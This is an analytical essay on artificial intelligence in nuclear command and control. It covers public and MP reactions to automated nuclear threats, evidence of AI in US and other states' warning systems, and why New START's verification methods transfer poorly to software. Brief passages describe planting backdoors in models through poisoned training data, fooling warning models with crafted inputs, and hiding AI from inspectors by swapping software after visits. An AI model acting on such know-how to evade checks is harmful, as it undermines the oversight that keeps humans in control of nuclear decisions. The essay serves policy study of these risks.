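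They tested the argument with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he explicitly threatens a nuclear strike but keeps control of the weapons. In another, an AI system will launch the weapons automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft. The table compares responses to these two threats.

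| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | Members of Parliament, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO crosses the line | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Less willing to cross the line | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by 0.18 on a 7-point scale |
| Accidental nuclear use seems more likely | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |

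In the 2023 version, Schwartz and Horowitz told people that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. They removed that phrase from the later studies because a real system might well have an override. Without the phrase, the effect on the public's willingness to cross the line was too uncertain to count as a finding.

Their 2026 article says that automation made the threats more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The claim about credibility holds for the public but not for the members of Parliament, who most resemble the people a real threat would target. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves concluded in 2025 that the result for MPs makes the incentive to automate "somewhat limited". Oddly, the MPs still became more willing to back down, even though they did not think a nuclear strike more likely. One explanation they offer is that the MPs were less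 sure of their estimates when they faced a machine they could not bargain with. Another is that politicians could more easily explain to voters why they backed down by pointing to such an unprecedented threat.

### Proving that nobody can stop the machine

Participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and that the automated system was on, so they did not have to wonder whether he was bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such doubt could weaken a threat, and they leave the question to future research. It would matter a great deal in a real crisis. The United States had testimony about Perimeter from a general and a designer, who contradicted each other on whether the automatic trigger existed.

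A leader who could win a confrontation by claiming to have automated the launch would be tempted to lie. Even a leader who did automate it would have strong reason to keep a secret way of stopping a launch that could destroy his own country. A driver in a game of chicken can let the other driver see him throw away his steering wheel, but a government would struggle to show that it had given up control of a launch. It could invite foreign officers into its bunker to watch a computer launch an unarmed missile. They would learn that the computer can launch a missile, but not that nobody can stop it, and a programmer could add an override as soon as they left.

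A state that wants to prove it has kept humans in control has the reverse problem, because visitors could not rule out a hidden automatic mode. Doubt does more damage to reassurance than to a threat. A threat can work if the target thinks there is a modest chance that the system is on, but a rival that sees the same chance of a hidden automatic launcher is not reassured.

Russia's leaders can exploit that doubt without revealing anything about how Perimeter works today. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand on social media during a public quarrel with Donald Trump. In response, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

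## What outsiders can learn about AI in today's nuclear command systems

Western analysts learned about Perimeter from Soviet officers and engineers, years after the system went on duty. American systems are easier to follow. The US military advertises for software suppliers and announces new warning systems in press releases, and its nuclear commanders answer senators' questions in public. Russia, China, Britain and France publish much less. Yet even the American record contains few confirmed cases of a trained model being used in NC3. Much of the AI that could influence a nuclear decision is in systems that are not labelled as nuclear.

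### The American record

In a June 2026 interview with DefenseScoop (*Combatant commands generating war plans 'faster and sooner' with AI*), Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, and the general in charge of military transport said their staffs increasingly use AI to plan routes and manage equipment. Correll spoke only briefly about nuclear weapons, saying STRATCOM would be "very deliberate" about the technology it used and would keep a human in the loop for decisions. Because STRATCOM also supplies surveillance and intelligence to the rest of the military, the interview doesn't show whether it has used any of the AI he praised for nuclear planning.

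Commanders also tend to reuse the same phrases. Correll's predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, said in 2024 that STRATCOM was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernize NC3, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. In October 2025, Correll also promised to explore "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" in his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. Outsiders can't tell from these statements what the military has chosen. None of the senators' eleven questions about NC3 asked about AI, and Correll didn't mention it in his answers to them. He did mention AI when discussing the radio spectrum, for which STRATCOM is building a tool he called "AI-ready".

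Major General Ty Neuman, who plans future forces at the Air Force command for bombers and land-based missiles, was more direct. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* quotes him as saying that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3. That is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's statement in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear-armed state intending to put AI directly into its NC3. The Federation of American Scientists memo goes further than Neuman and states that simpler forms of AI are already at work in early-warning sensors. Some of this disagreement is probably about definitions. "Simpler forms of AI" can include hand-written rules, which the military has used since the Cold War, and analysts differ on which sensors belong to NC3.

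The best-documented trained model is a filter for false missile tracks from the Space Force's infrared warning satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). As sensors become more sensitive, they pick up more things that are not missiles. C4ISRNET, a defense technology news site, reported in January 2024 that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to tell these apart from missiles. The software compares each track with profiles of real missiles, using features such as speed, shape and altitude. It flags tracks that do not fit as doubtful and passes them to an operator, who decides whether they are real.

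Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* gives a figure of about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch. An 80% cut would still leave about 240. The percentage also doesn't show how often the software would flag a real missile as doubtful, a much worse mistake. Northrop planned to deliver the software in early 2025, but Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (November 2026) still described what it could do "if successful". Outsiders therefore know that a company built a trained model for satellites that warn of nuclear attack, but not whether warning officers rely on it.

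Procurement notices can be more specific, because companies need to know what to bid on. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Its notice *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with a deadline in September 2026, was for AI software to combine satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into a single picture of space and missile threats. New data would have to reach the user within five seconds, and ideally two. The software would send its results to people's screens and directly to other computers that automate parts of command and control. Its alerts would support an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or a fully automated process. DIU's description of the project does not mention nuclear weapons, and it shows only what the Pentagon hopes to buy.

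Funding decisions are better evidence that a system will last. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) described a memo in which the deputy defense secretary made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", which gives it stable funding. Maven is a Palantir data platform that commanders use to analyze intelligence and run operations. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands, including STRATCOM, use it and that the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, supply chains and budgeting. Neither article shows that STRATCOM uses it to plan nuclear strikes.

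In the most recent overall assessment, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Defense Department to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The military used AI for planning and intelligence in its recent campaign in Iran. Their one example of continuing progress within NC3 is cybersecurity. A program that defends a network may be able to disconnect a computer it classifies as infected, and in NC3 that computer could be carrying a warning or a launch order. An outsider would want to know whether the program can disconnect it without a person's approval.

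### Russia, China, Britain and France

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), which the US State Department helped to fund, is a useful starting point for the other four recognized nuclear-weapon states. Saltini commissioned bibliographies from experts on each of the four and researched the United States from open documents. She sorted the references by whether they came from officials or outside experts, and by five functions: early warning, surveillance and reconnaissance, decision support, targeting, and secure communication. Official American and French sources touched on all five functions, British and Chinese ones on three each, and Russian ones on none.

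That count overstates France's openness by putting it level with the United States. French official documents discuss military AI in general, but Saltini found a "noticeable absence" of discussion of its role in nuclear weapons. She attributes this to French specialists' view that the technology is too immature to take seriously in nuclear doctrine, and to a tradition of debate about deterrence so conservative that raising the subject can look like a departure from it. Some entries for other countries are also weak. The official Chinese entry on early warning records only that China wants to improve it, without mentioning AI.

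Britain is relatively open about defense planning but has published almost nothing on AI in its nuclear strategy beyond the promise of human control. Lord Coaker's answer to Lord West fits that pattern.

Chinese officials publish few details about AI in their nuclear command systems, so foreign analysts rely on indirect hints and China's general technical progress. Chinese specialists do write about the subject, and they see uses for AI in early warning, missile guidance, and predicting where an enemy will deploy nuclear weapons, though some also consider it too immature to support nuclear decisions. Their articles show which ideas are being discussed, but may reveal little about what the armed forces have installed.

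Russian specialists, by contrast, say some AI is already in use, mainly to guard sites and patrol routes and to support day-to-day decisions. This claim is more believable than most expert writing because it fits what Sergei Karakaev, commander of Russia's land-based missiles, said in 2024 about introducing AI for some routine operations. Saltini also found discussion of using AI to send launch orders semi-automatically, which is close to what Perimeter's command rockets were built to do. She published in 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI, so any of these countries may have changed how it uses AI since then.

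The table grades each kind of evidence by how much it can establish about AI in NC3.

| Evidence | Example | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding decision | Maven as a program of record | Strong on use in general | No stated nuclear role |
| Contractor's account | Northrop's filter | Fairly strong on purpose | The company has a product to sell, and may not have delivered it |
| Procurement notice | DIU's synthesis engine | Strong on what the military wants | The military may never buy it |
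| Commander's statement | Correll's interview | Moderate on general direction | Few specific systems |
| Answer to parliament | Lord Coaker on British nuclear command | Weak | Covers who decides, and leaves out AI |
| Expert writing | Russian and Chinese specialists | Weak unless an official confirms it | May describe hopes or theories |

Northrop's 80% is the only measure of reliability in any of these examples, and it covers only one of the two kinds of error.

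### Why governments keep the details secret

The nuclear-armed states rarely reveal which kinds of algorithm they use or plan to use in NC3, and they hide the plans that the software would serve. Christopher Ford, who oversaw arms control at the State Department in 2020, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that the public knows very little about the options a US president would receive during an attack warning, and thinks "that's surely for the best". He suspects that the president has quite a limited menu of prepared strikes, and that an AI tool could help by adapting a plan within minutes, for example to spare certain targets, and by estimating civilian deaths. If STRATCOM had such a tool, foreign governments would want to know about it more than almost any other, but it would be among the last things the United States would show them because it would contain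 the war plans.

Governments also fear that disclosure would help an attacker. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) warns that replacing NC3's old analog equipment with digital systems creates "unprecedented vulnerabilities", including to cyberattack. The organization's memo on AI risk describes how trained models add further vulnerabilities. An attacker could plant a hidden backdoor by slipping bad examples into the training data or tampering with the code, or could feed a model already in use inputs designed to fool it. Large models are so hard to interpret that the damage could spread before anyone noticed.

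The public already knows that Northrop's filter uses speed, shape and altitude, but an enemy who had the exact profiles could look for a flight path that the software would flag as doubtful. Northrop also planned to retrain the software as foreign weapons changed, so an enemy who knew where the training data came from could stage misleading test flights to corrupt the next version. Hackers who had a list of subcontractors would know whose computers to break into. But a foreign inspector would want much of the same information to judge whether the filter works.

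Some disclosures would be much safer than others. If the United States announced that a trained model screens missile tracks and that an officer reviews every track it rejects, an attacker would gain very little. The Pentagon has already published riskier details. DIU's notice includes the normal and peak data rates its software must handle, which would interest anyone planning to overload it. DIU accepted that risk because it needed companies to bid. A government might accept a similar risk to get reassurance from a rival.

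Legislators can learn more than the public, but they often cannot share it. When senators asked Correll for his "unclassified assessment" of NC3 cybersecurity, he replied in writing that overall confidence remained high and that the military had made "tremendous strides" with money from Congress. A reader could not tell from this which weaknesses remained. At a March 2025 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, a senator said she looked forward to hearing more in closed session about how STRATCOM would cope with delays in modernization. Even people with clearances may not see the whole system, because the United States divides the buying of NC3 equipment among many organizations.

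Allies have less leverage than legislators because they do not control the budget. Correll lists regular talks on nuclear deterrence with NATO, South Korea, Japan, Australia and Britain, which he presents as a way to strengthen deterrence and reassure allies. An ally can judge whether the United States would defend it without knowing how the warning software works, and sharing those details with more governments would give spies more targets.

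### Software that serves conventional and nuclear forces

A government willing to disclose its nuclear AI would first have to decide which AI counts as nuclear. Shanahan explains that American doctrine treats NC3 as the means of exercising nuclear command and control, the president's authority over the weapons. One of the five functions of nuclear command and control, situation monitoring, includes gathering information on possible targets and important events around the world. This covers a great deal of ordinary intelligence work. The Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and a "staggering number" of other sensors and networks feed into the nuclear enterprise or could.

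Shanahan mainly argues that leaders could keep AI out of the formal nuclear chain and still act on its conclusions. For example, an officer might use a large language model to summarize reports for a conventional mission. The summary could go into a broader assessment, which a nuclear planner later reads without knowing that a model wrote part of it. If the planner's software then builds on that assessment, an early mistake can grow. Shanahan expects AI agents, programs that can take actions across a network by themselves, to make such effects even harder to predict.

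Shanahan thinks AI is "all but certain" to enter these neighboring systems. He wants officials to disclose any generative AI they use in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants the military to map the ways AI in conventional systems could influence a nuclear decision, from the most likely to the most dangerous. Such a map would also be very useful to a foreign inspector, so the military would probably classify it.

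Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon is concentrating its AI efforts on planning and intelligence analysis, the same neighboring systems that worry Shanahan. AI's influence on nuclear decisions could therefore grow rapidly even if adoption inside NC3 is slow.

Maven shows how quickly civilian and military AI can become hard to tell apart. In late 2024 it gained a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries and communications nodes, and rank them by importance. Companies and individuals also use Claude for everyday work, so finding it on a military computer would reveal little about the computer's purpose. Outsiders would have the same trouble in China, where the government's "Military-Civil Fusion" policy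 aims to bring civilian technology into the armed forces.

Conventional targeting software can also affect an enemy's nuclear decisions. Ford points out that some command centers control both conventional and nuclear forces. A program that ranks targets for a conventional war might put such a center near the top. If the United States then destroyed it, the enemy's leaders could conclude that a nuclear attack had begun, or that they must use their nuclear weapons before they lost control of them. Inspecting every computer in American NC3 would not reveal this risk, because the targeting software is outside that system. Ford thinks the nuclear risks from AI in conventional war may be much greater than those from AI within nuclear command.

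This is a serious difficulty for any agreement limited to NC3, but a rule that kept AI from issuing launch orders would still remove one danger, even if it did not restrict the targeting program.

### How AI could reach the president through a shared warning system

FORGE, the ground system for America's infrared satellites, shows how one piece of software can serve many missions. In September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted new data-processing software for the system, according to Space Operations Command. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, lists FORGE's uses as missile warning and tracking, missile defense, battlespace awareness, technical intelligence, and civil and environmental monitoring. An intelligence squadron has its own FORGE workstation. The system has an open design so that the military can more easily add commercial and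 open-source software from different suppliers.

The announcement does not mention AI. But suppose that the intelligence squadron began to use a trained model to identify missiles, and that the military also bought the data-fusion software in DIU's notice. A mistake could then reach the president as follows:

1. During a conventional war, the enemy fires a new type of missile with a conventional warhead. The satellites detect its heat, and FORGE sends the track to both the warning officers and the intelligence squadron.
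2. The squadron's model has no examples of the new missile. The closest match in its training data is a nuclear-armed type, so it gives the missile that label.
3. An analyst repeats the label in an intelligence report.
4. The fusion software takes in the satellite track and the report. It counts them as two separate sources and raises its estimate that the missile is nuclear.
5. The officers who advise the president see a high-confidence assessment with two sources behind it.

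Radar would not correct this mistake. It would correctly confirm that a missile was in the air, but it could not identify the kind of warhead. Dual phenomenology, the American rule that two kinds of sensor must agree, protects better against false reports of a missile than against mislabeling a real one. The president would still make the decision, so the chain would be consistent with the narrower pledges of human control.

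In this example, one model belonged to an intelligence unit and the other to a project on space threats. Neither was put into a system labeled as nuclear, so if Russia or China asked the United States to list the AI in its NC3, an American official could leave out both without lying.

Good design could reduce the danger. DIU wants its software to show where each piece of data came from, so an officer with enough time could discover that the two sources were really one. Participants in crisis exercises that Saltini describes also wanted separate early-warning systems that did not rely on the same AI data. A foreign government could not tell whether the United States had taken either precaution.

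The US military does, however, already have to define the boundaries of at least one system, its official attack-warning network, called the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system. STRATCOM is responsible for the system's integrity, while US Space Command runs the sensors, the warning center and the software that fuses their data. In his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Correll said STRATCOM's duties include certification and end-to-end testing. The military must therefore know which equipment it has approved for attack warning. As a manageable first disclosure, it could state which approved parts contain trained models. This would be far easier to define than a list of all the AI that might influence a president.

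That boundary is likely to become less clear. Correll supports adding data from "non-traditional" sensors, those outside the established warning network, because they could make warnings more accurate at a reasonable cost. Each new source could come with its own software. The intelligence report in the example could also reach the president's advisers without passing through the official warning system.

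## The New START treaty and why its methods do not carry over to software

Under New START, the United States and Russia checked lists of each other's missiles and bombers. The treaty, the last one limiting their nuclear arsenals, took effect in 2011 and expired on February 5, 2026. Its checks suited large, expensive objects that are hard to hide. Most of them would work badly for software, for example if the United States published a list of the trained models in its attack-warning network and Russia wanted to check it.

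### How the two sides checked each other's missiles

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on long-range weapons, and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. A warhead on a usable missile counted as deployed, while one in storage did not. US officials say both sides met the limits by 2018, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

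The checks began with declarations. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) explains that the two sides kept a database of the numbers, types and locations of the weapons that the treaty limited, and updated it twice a year. The database also gave the number of warheads on each deployed missile or bomber, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes was a first for an arms control treaty. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifying number that inspectors could look up. When a weapon moved or changed status, its owner notified the other side. The two governments had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications by 2012, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

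Each side could also make 18 inspections a year. A U.S. State Department summary divides them into ten visits to sites with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones. The two governments relied on satellites for the rest of the monitoring. Both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, which ruled out jamming them or putting nets over mobile missiles. They also shared data from a few missile test flights each year, although Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the treaty did not need this and that some senators had insisted on it.

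New START's verification measures worked together to track each new Russian mobile missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so American satellites could watch it leave. Later notifications reported where it went, and inspectors who visited that base could check the number on the missile against the database. To build up a secret force, Russia would have had to get unnumbered missiles out of the factory unseen and then keep them away from every base inspectors might visit. The Union of Concerned Scientists judged that the United States would detect any militarily significant breach.

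The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, The Republic reported. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, says Russia rebuffed American efforts to restart them in late 2022. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to keep to the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld its own data, notifications and inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. In September 2025 Russia offered to respect the limits for another year without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found no sign that he replied to the offer before the treaty expired. *New START* (Sobhan, 2026) reported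 that the two countries then had no limits on their arsenals for the first time in decades.

After New START inspections stopped in 2020, each side could still watch the other's silos and submarine bases by satellite. If a treaty on software lost its inspections, each side would have to rely on spies, leaks and whatever the other government chose to publish.

### The same tools in a command system

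A limit on warheads makes sense because each warhead is a separate object and adds to the damage a state can do. AI models are harder to count. A program that predicts when parts will wear out and a program that identifies missile launches would each count as one model, although a mistake by the launch detector would be far more dangerous. The military could also copy the launch detector onto a hundred computers in minutes, at almost no cost, and it is unclear whether it would then have one model or a hundred.

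The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, defines the amount of plutonium needed for one bomb, a "significant quantity", as 8 kilograms. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda considers whether computing power could have a similar threshold. He finds that question much harder to resolve, because a model's abilities also depend on its data, training methods and design. For nuclear command, banning a particular function would make more sense than setting a limit on computing power. States could agree, for example, that no trained model may issue a launch order.

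Satellites would contribute little, because a command bunker looks the same from orbit with or without an AI model inside. The largest AI models require data centers big enough to see, but Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that running a trained model generally takes much less computing than training it. A narrow program that sorts missile tracks might never need a large data center, even for training.

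Declarations would carry over better, even without a good way to check them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that a state that has to report in detail is more likely to contradict itself if it lies. Syria, for example, told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. An American declaration that no trained model screens missile tracks would raise similar doubts, because Northrop Grumman has publicly described developing a filter for that purpose. Russia and China publish far less that could expose a false declaration.

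Advance notice would be awkward for software because engineers sometimes have to repair a security flaw the same day. If they had to give 48 hours' notice of an urgent repair, a rival would learn when the warning computers were vulnerable. Identifiers would only partly work. Inspectors could use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, to check that a program matches an approved copy, but they could not use it to find out how many other copies exist or which program the computer will run tomorrow.

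On-site inspections have the same weakness. New START's inspectors mostly counted weapons and measured their length, which would reveal little in a room full of servers. Inspectors who could read every program in the room might find nothing forbidden, but Lamberth and Scharre observe that the host could update the software after they left, which is far quicker and easier than building another missile. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that inspections can be more than a weak option until someone solves this problem.

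Lamberth and Scharre suggest two possible solutions. Inspectors could leave behind devices that report any change to the software, or the host could put the approved program into hardware that is difficult to alter, such as read-only memory. Leaving monitors behind has a precedent in earlier treaties, under which American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk factory and checked what came out through its gates. That worked because a missile could leave only through a large exit, whereas an AI model could enter a command center on a memory stick. A monitoring device could also cause a crisis. They imagine a state improving its software just before a conflict, which sets off an alert and leads its rivals to assume that it is breaking the agreement.

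Fixed hardware would suit some parts of NC3 better than others. A device that checks whether a launch order is authentic does a narrow job and may rarely need to change, so a government might accept a permanent design. Northrop, however, planned to retrain its missile filter as foreign weapons changed, and freezing that program would make it less accurate every year.

Switching software after an inspection would also be risky. A military that planned to rely on a secret warning model would want to test it on live data, train officers to use it and write procedures for when it fails. Those preparations take time and involve many people, some of whom might reveal the plan. But a state could do much of the work at another site, or keep the model running alongside the approved system and connect it only in a crisis.

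### Lin's case that limits are unverifiable

Herbert Lin gives the bluntest version of the pessimistic view in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. He is responding to commentators who hope to control military AI much as governments have controlled nuclear arms, and cites a 2025 article by Haleema Saadia and three co-authors, *AI and Nuclear Decisions: Toward an Arms Control Framework*, as an example. His argument runs as follows:

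1. Nuclear-armed rivals fear each other's AI, so none will accept limits unless the others do too.
2. In past nuclear arms control, a state could generally see the weapons it was limiting. Its satellites could watch the construction of submarines and silos, and could observe missile tests.
3. Civilian needs drive most AI work, and it takes place behind closed doors where satellites cannot see.
4. Inspectors on site cannot tell what a computer is doing unless they view the code that is actually running on it.
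5. A determined cheat could easily disguise the purpose of that code.

Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command "would be fundamentally unverifiable". Since states would also have to give up useful technology, he thinks they should manage the risks of their own systems rather than rely on such agreements.

The second premise leaves out much of what New START's inspectors did. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile's nose, so inspectors checked in person. The IAEA also tracks nuclear material inside buildings, much of it in commercial plants. Lin is right that satellites made arms control much easier, but governments have also verified things that satellites could not see.

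The civilian origins of AI are also less of an obstacle than they seem. Baker points out that nuclear power poses a similar problem, because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Inspectors have nevertheless monitored civilian plants for about 50 years, and no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under the IAEA's standard inspection agreements. Uranium and plutonium are easier to monitor because they are rare and radioactive, and software is neither. But Lin's premise concerns where people develop AI, while an agreement on nuclear command would restrict where the military installs it, so inspectors would not need to visit every AI company to learn whether a model is connected to the launch system.

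Civilian development matters more for Lin's starting concern, AI that helps a state destroy its enemy's weapons in a first strike. A program that finds submarines in sonar data could look much like one that tracks whales, and it could run on almost any computer. Lin applies the same conclusion to AI inside nuclear command, where inspectors would have fewer places to look.

His fourth and fifth premises are the strongest, but the need to see the running code shows only that an inspection would have to be extremely intrusive. Disguise is a bigger problem for a trained model, because even an honest owner cannot explain everything in its weights. Inspectors could partly avoid this problem by checking what the computer is connected to. If nothing on it can send a signal to the launch equipment, they don't need to know what each program is for. That would help with a ban on AI launch orders, but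 much less with a model that advises officers, since its output could reach them by screen, paper or telephone.

Lin adds in an endnote that Lamberth and Scharre reached a similar conclusion, but they call AI arms control "difficult but not impossible". They suggest four ways to verify it: intrusive inspections, limits on physical features, limits on visible behavior, and control of computing hardware. Limits on physical features would avoid the need to read code. Governments worried about swarms of smart drones, for example, could ban all small armed drones, smart or not. A similar ban for nuclear weapons might cover uncrewed vehicles that carry them, such as Russia's Poseidon.

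Most of these ideas fail for a warning center or a planning office. Lamberth and Scharre concede that a rival probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command. Controls on computing hardware work best at the training stage and would do little to stop a military from running a small model it already has. For most of NC3, that leaves intrusive inspections, which they consider weak because software can be updated. On this subject they are much closer to Lin's view than their general optimism suggests.

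Baker is more hopeful, but he is writing about rules for training very large models on thousands of specialized chips. He suggests building tamper-evident logs into the chips to record what they have done. He argues that, with enough preparation, such a system would face difficulties no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have already managed. He may be right about large data centers, but his system would not cover a warning model that runs on a few ordinary processors.

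The last step of Lin's argument, from "unverifiable" to "do not rely on it", is open to a different objection. Lamberth and Scharre find that states keep agreements mostly because they fear retaliation in kind. Their examples of restraint without formal inspections include the treaty banning cluster munitions and the Cold War superpowers' unwritten restraint on anti-satellite weapons. They also find that states are most willing to give up weapons of low military value. Chris McGuire thinks automating the launch decision offers little benefit, so by that logic a ban on it would be easier to keep without inspections than a ban on AI in early warning.

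Lamberth and Scharre also warn about rules that states can break by accident. Britain and Germany both began the Second World War hoping to avoid bombing cities, but that restraint ended after German aircraft bombed central London by mistake in August 1940. A ban on AI in anything that informs a nuclear decision could also be broken by accident, for instance by the officer in Shanahan's example who summarizes reports with a language model.

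### How much certainty an agreement needs

Lin does not say how good verification would have to be. Paul Nitze's test requires only the timely detection of militarily significant violations. Baker writes that nuclear inspections similarly aim to make detection likely enough to deter cheating. For the most sensitive material at declared plants, the IAEA aims for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion.

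This lower standard helps less with software than with missiles, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on some of them. Inspectors count the warheads on ten missiles chosen at random each year. For software, suppose they visit 18 of the roughly 250 systems in American NC3 and always recognize a banned model when they see one.

| Violation | Inspected in a year | Chance of finding it |
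|---|---|---|
| Extra warheads on 100 of 400 missiles | 10 missiles | About 95% |
| Extra warheads on 1 of 400 missiles | 10 missiles | 2.5% |
| A banned model in 1 of 250 command systems | 18 systems | About 7% |

If a quarter of the missiles violate the treaty, inspectors who check ten have only about a 5% chance of missing every violation. They would probably miss a single overloaded missile, but a few extra warheads hardly matter between arsenals of this size. A single banned AI model, however, could have serious consequences if it selects which missile tracks the warning officers see.

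If a narrower agreement covered only five systems, such as those that transmit launch orders, 18 visits a year would be enough to inspect each one at least three times. This is a good reason to begin with a short list of dangerous functions instead of all AI in NC3.

Inspectors would still have to find the violation in time. A yearly visit might be enough to catch an automated launcher that a state meant to operate for decades, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, but not a model that a general connected on the second day of a crisis. Baker notes that whistleblowers and spies have also exposed secret nuclear programs. They might expose a large AI project too, although news of Perimeter took eight years to reach the Western public.

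Inspectors can also look in the wrong place. Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons in the early 1990s while under IAEA inspection. It used secret facilities, some next door to buildings inspectors were visiting, because its agreement was designed to check only the sites it had declared. An inspection limited to systems labelled as nuclear command would similarly miss the intelligence systems next to them.

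After Iraq, governments negotiated agreements that let inspectors investigate suspicious sites elsewhere. Baker concludes that states should start with a limited system that they can easily expand. The first IAEA inspections covered only research reactors, and short-notice visits would once have seemed an unacceptable violation of sovereignty. But nuclear inspectors' wider powers rely partly on physical traces. Inspectors can wipe a cloth across a surface and find uranium particles the owner failed to clean up. A deleted program may also leave records, but its owner controls the computer that stores them.

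### Confirming a fact without revealing a secret

Even a perfect method of reading software would be useless if no government would let a rival use it. Nuclear inspectors have long faced this problem with warheads, because warhead designs are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Under New START, the host opened the front of the missile and put a soft cover over the warheads so that inspectors could count the shapes underneath without seeing their technical details.

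A treaty that limited warheads in storage would need more sophisticated methods. Inspectors would have to decide whether a sealed container held a real warhead or a fake, a task called warhead authentication. A cheating state might hand over a fake for destruction and keep the real warhead. A radiation detector could help, because plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays with characteristic energies. But the full measurement could also reveal the warhead's contents and design.

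Engineers deal with this by placing an information barrier, a combination of hardware and software, between the detector and the inspector. It works in four steps:

1. The two sides agree on the test. The device might check whether the container holds more than a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium, or whether its radiation matches that of a warhead that both sides accept as real.
2. The detector measures the container, and the data go only to a computer inside the barrier.
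3. The computer compares the measurement with the agreed standard.
4. It shows the inspectors a green light for a pass or a red one for a failure, and then erases the data.

The inspectors learn one fact, and the design stays secret. A similar tool for NC3 might examine a classified program and show a green light if it matches the version both sides approved earlier. Lamberth and Scharre hope that future methods of this kind could confirm how software behaves without exposing private information.

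Both sides then have to trust the measuring device. The host fears that a device built by the inspectors would secretly record the measurements. The inspectors fear that a device built by the host would show a green light whatever it measured. One solution is to build several identical devices together and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. They can also test the device on a known radioactive source, and on an empty container that should fail. Baker describes comparable precautions in existing treaties, under which hosts check the inspectors' equipment for spying devices and inspectors use reference materials to check that nobody has sabotaged it. Simple electronics also help because they have fewer places to hide an extra function.

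These precautions would be harder to apply to software. A warhead's radiation comes from the material itself, and its owner cannot change the physics that determines the reading, whereas a program has no comparable signal. If the device requests a copy of the software from the host's computer, the computer could supply the approved program while running another. To rule that out, the inspectors would need close control of the hardware, which could mean attaching a rival's equipment to the machines that carry launch orders. A general would have good reason to refuse, since equipment that can read those machines might also be able to disrupt them.

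Warhead authentication usually tests whether something is present in one sealed container, but an agreement on AI would also often require proof that something is absent from a whole network. Finding no banned model on one computer would not rule out its presence on others.

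## An inspection design for proving that AI cannot issue a command

Searching a whole command network for forbidden AI may be hopeless, so Mittelsteadt published a design in 2021 that narrows the inspectors' task. They check only whether any AI in a system can command one particular function, such as firing a weapon. The military can keep as much AI as it likes in most of the system. Mittelsteadt had machines like military drones in mind, and he offered his ideas as possibilities for engineers to develop. They suit nuclear weapons in one respect, because the states that have pledged human control broadly agree that a person should make the decision to launch.

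### Open zones and closed zones

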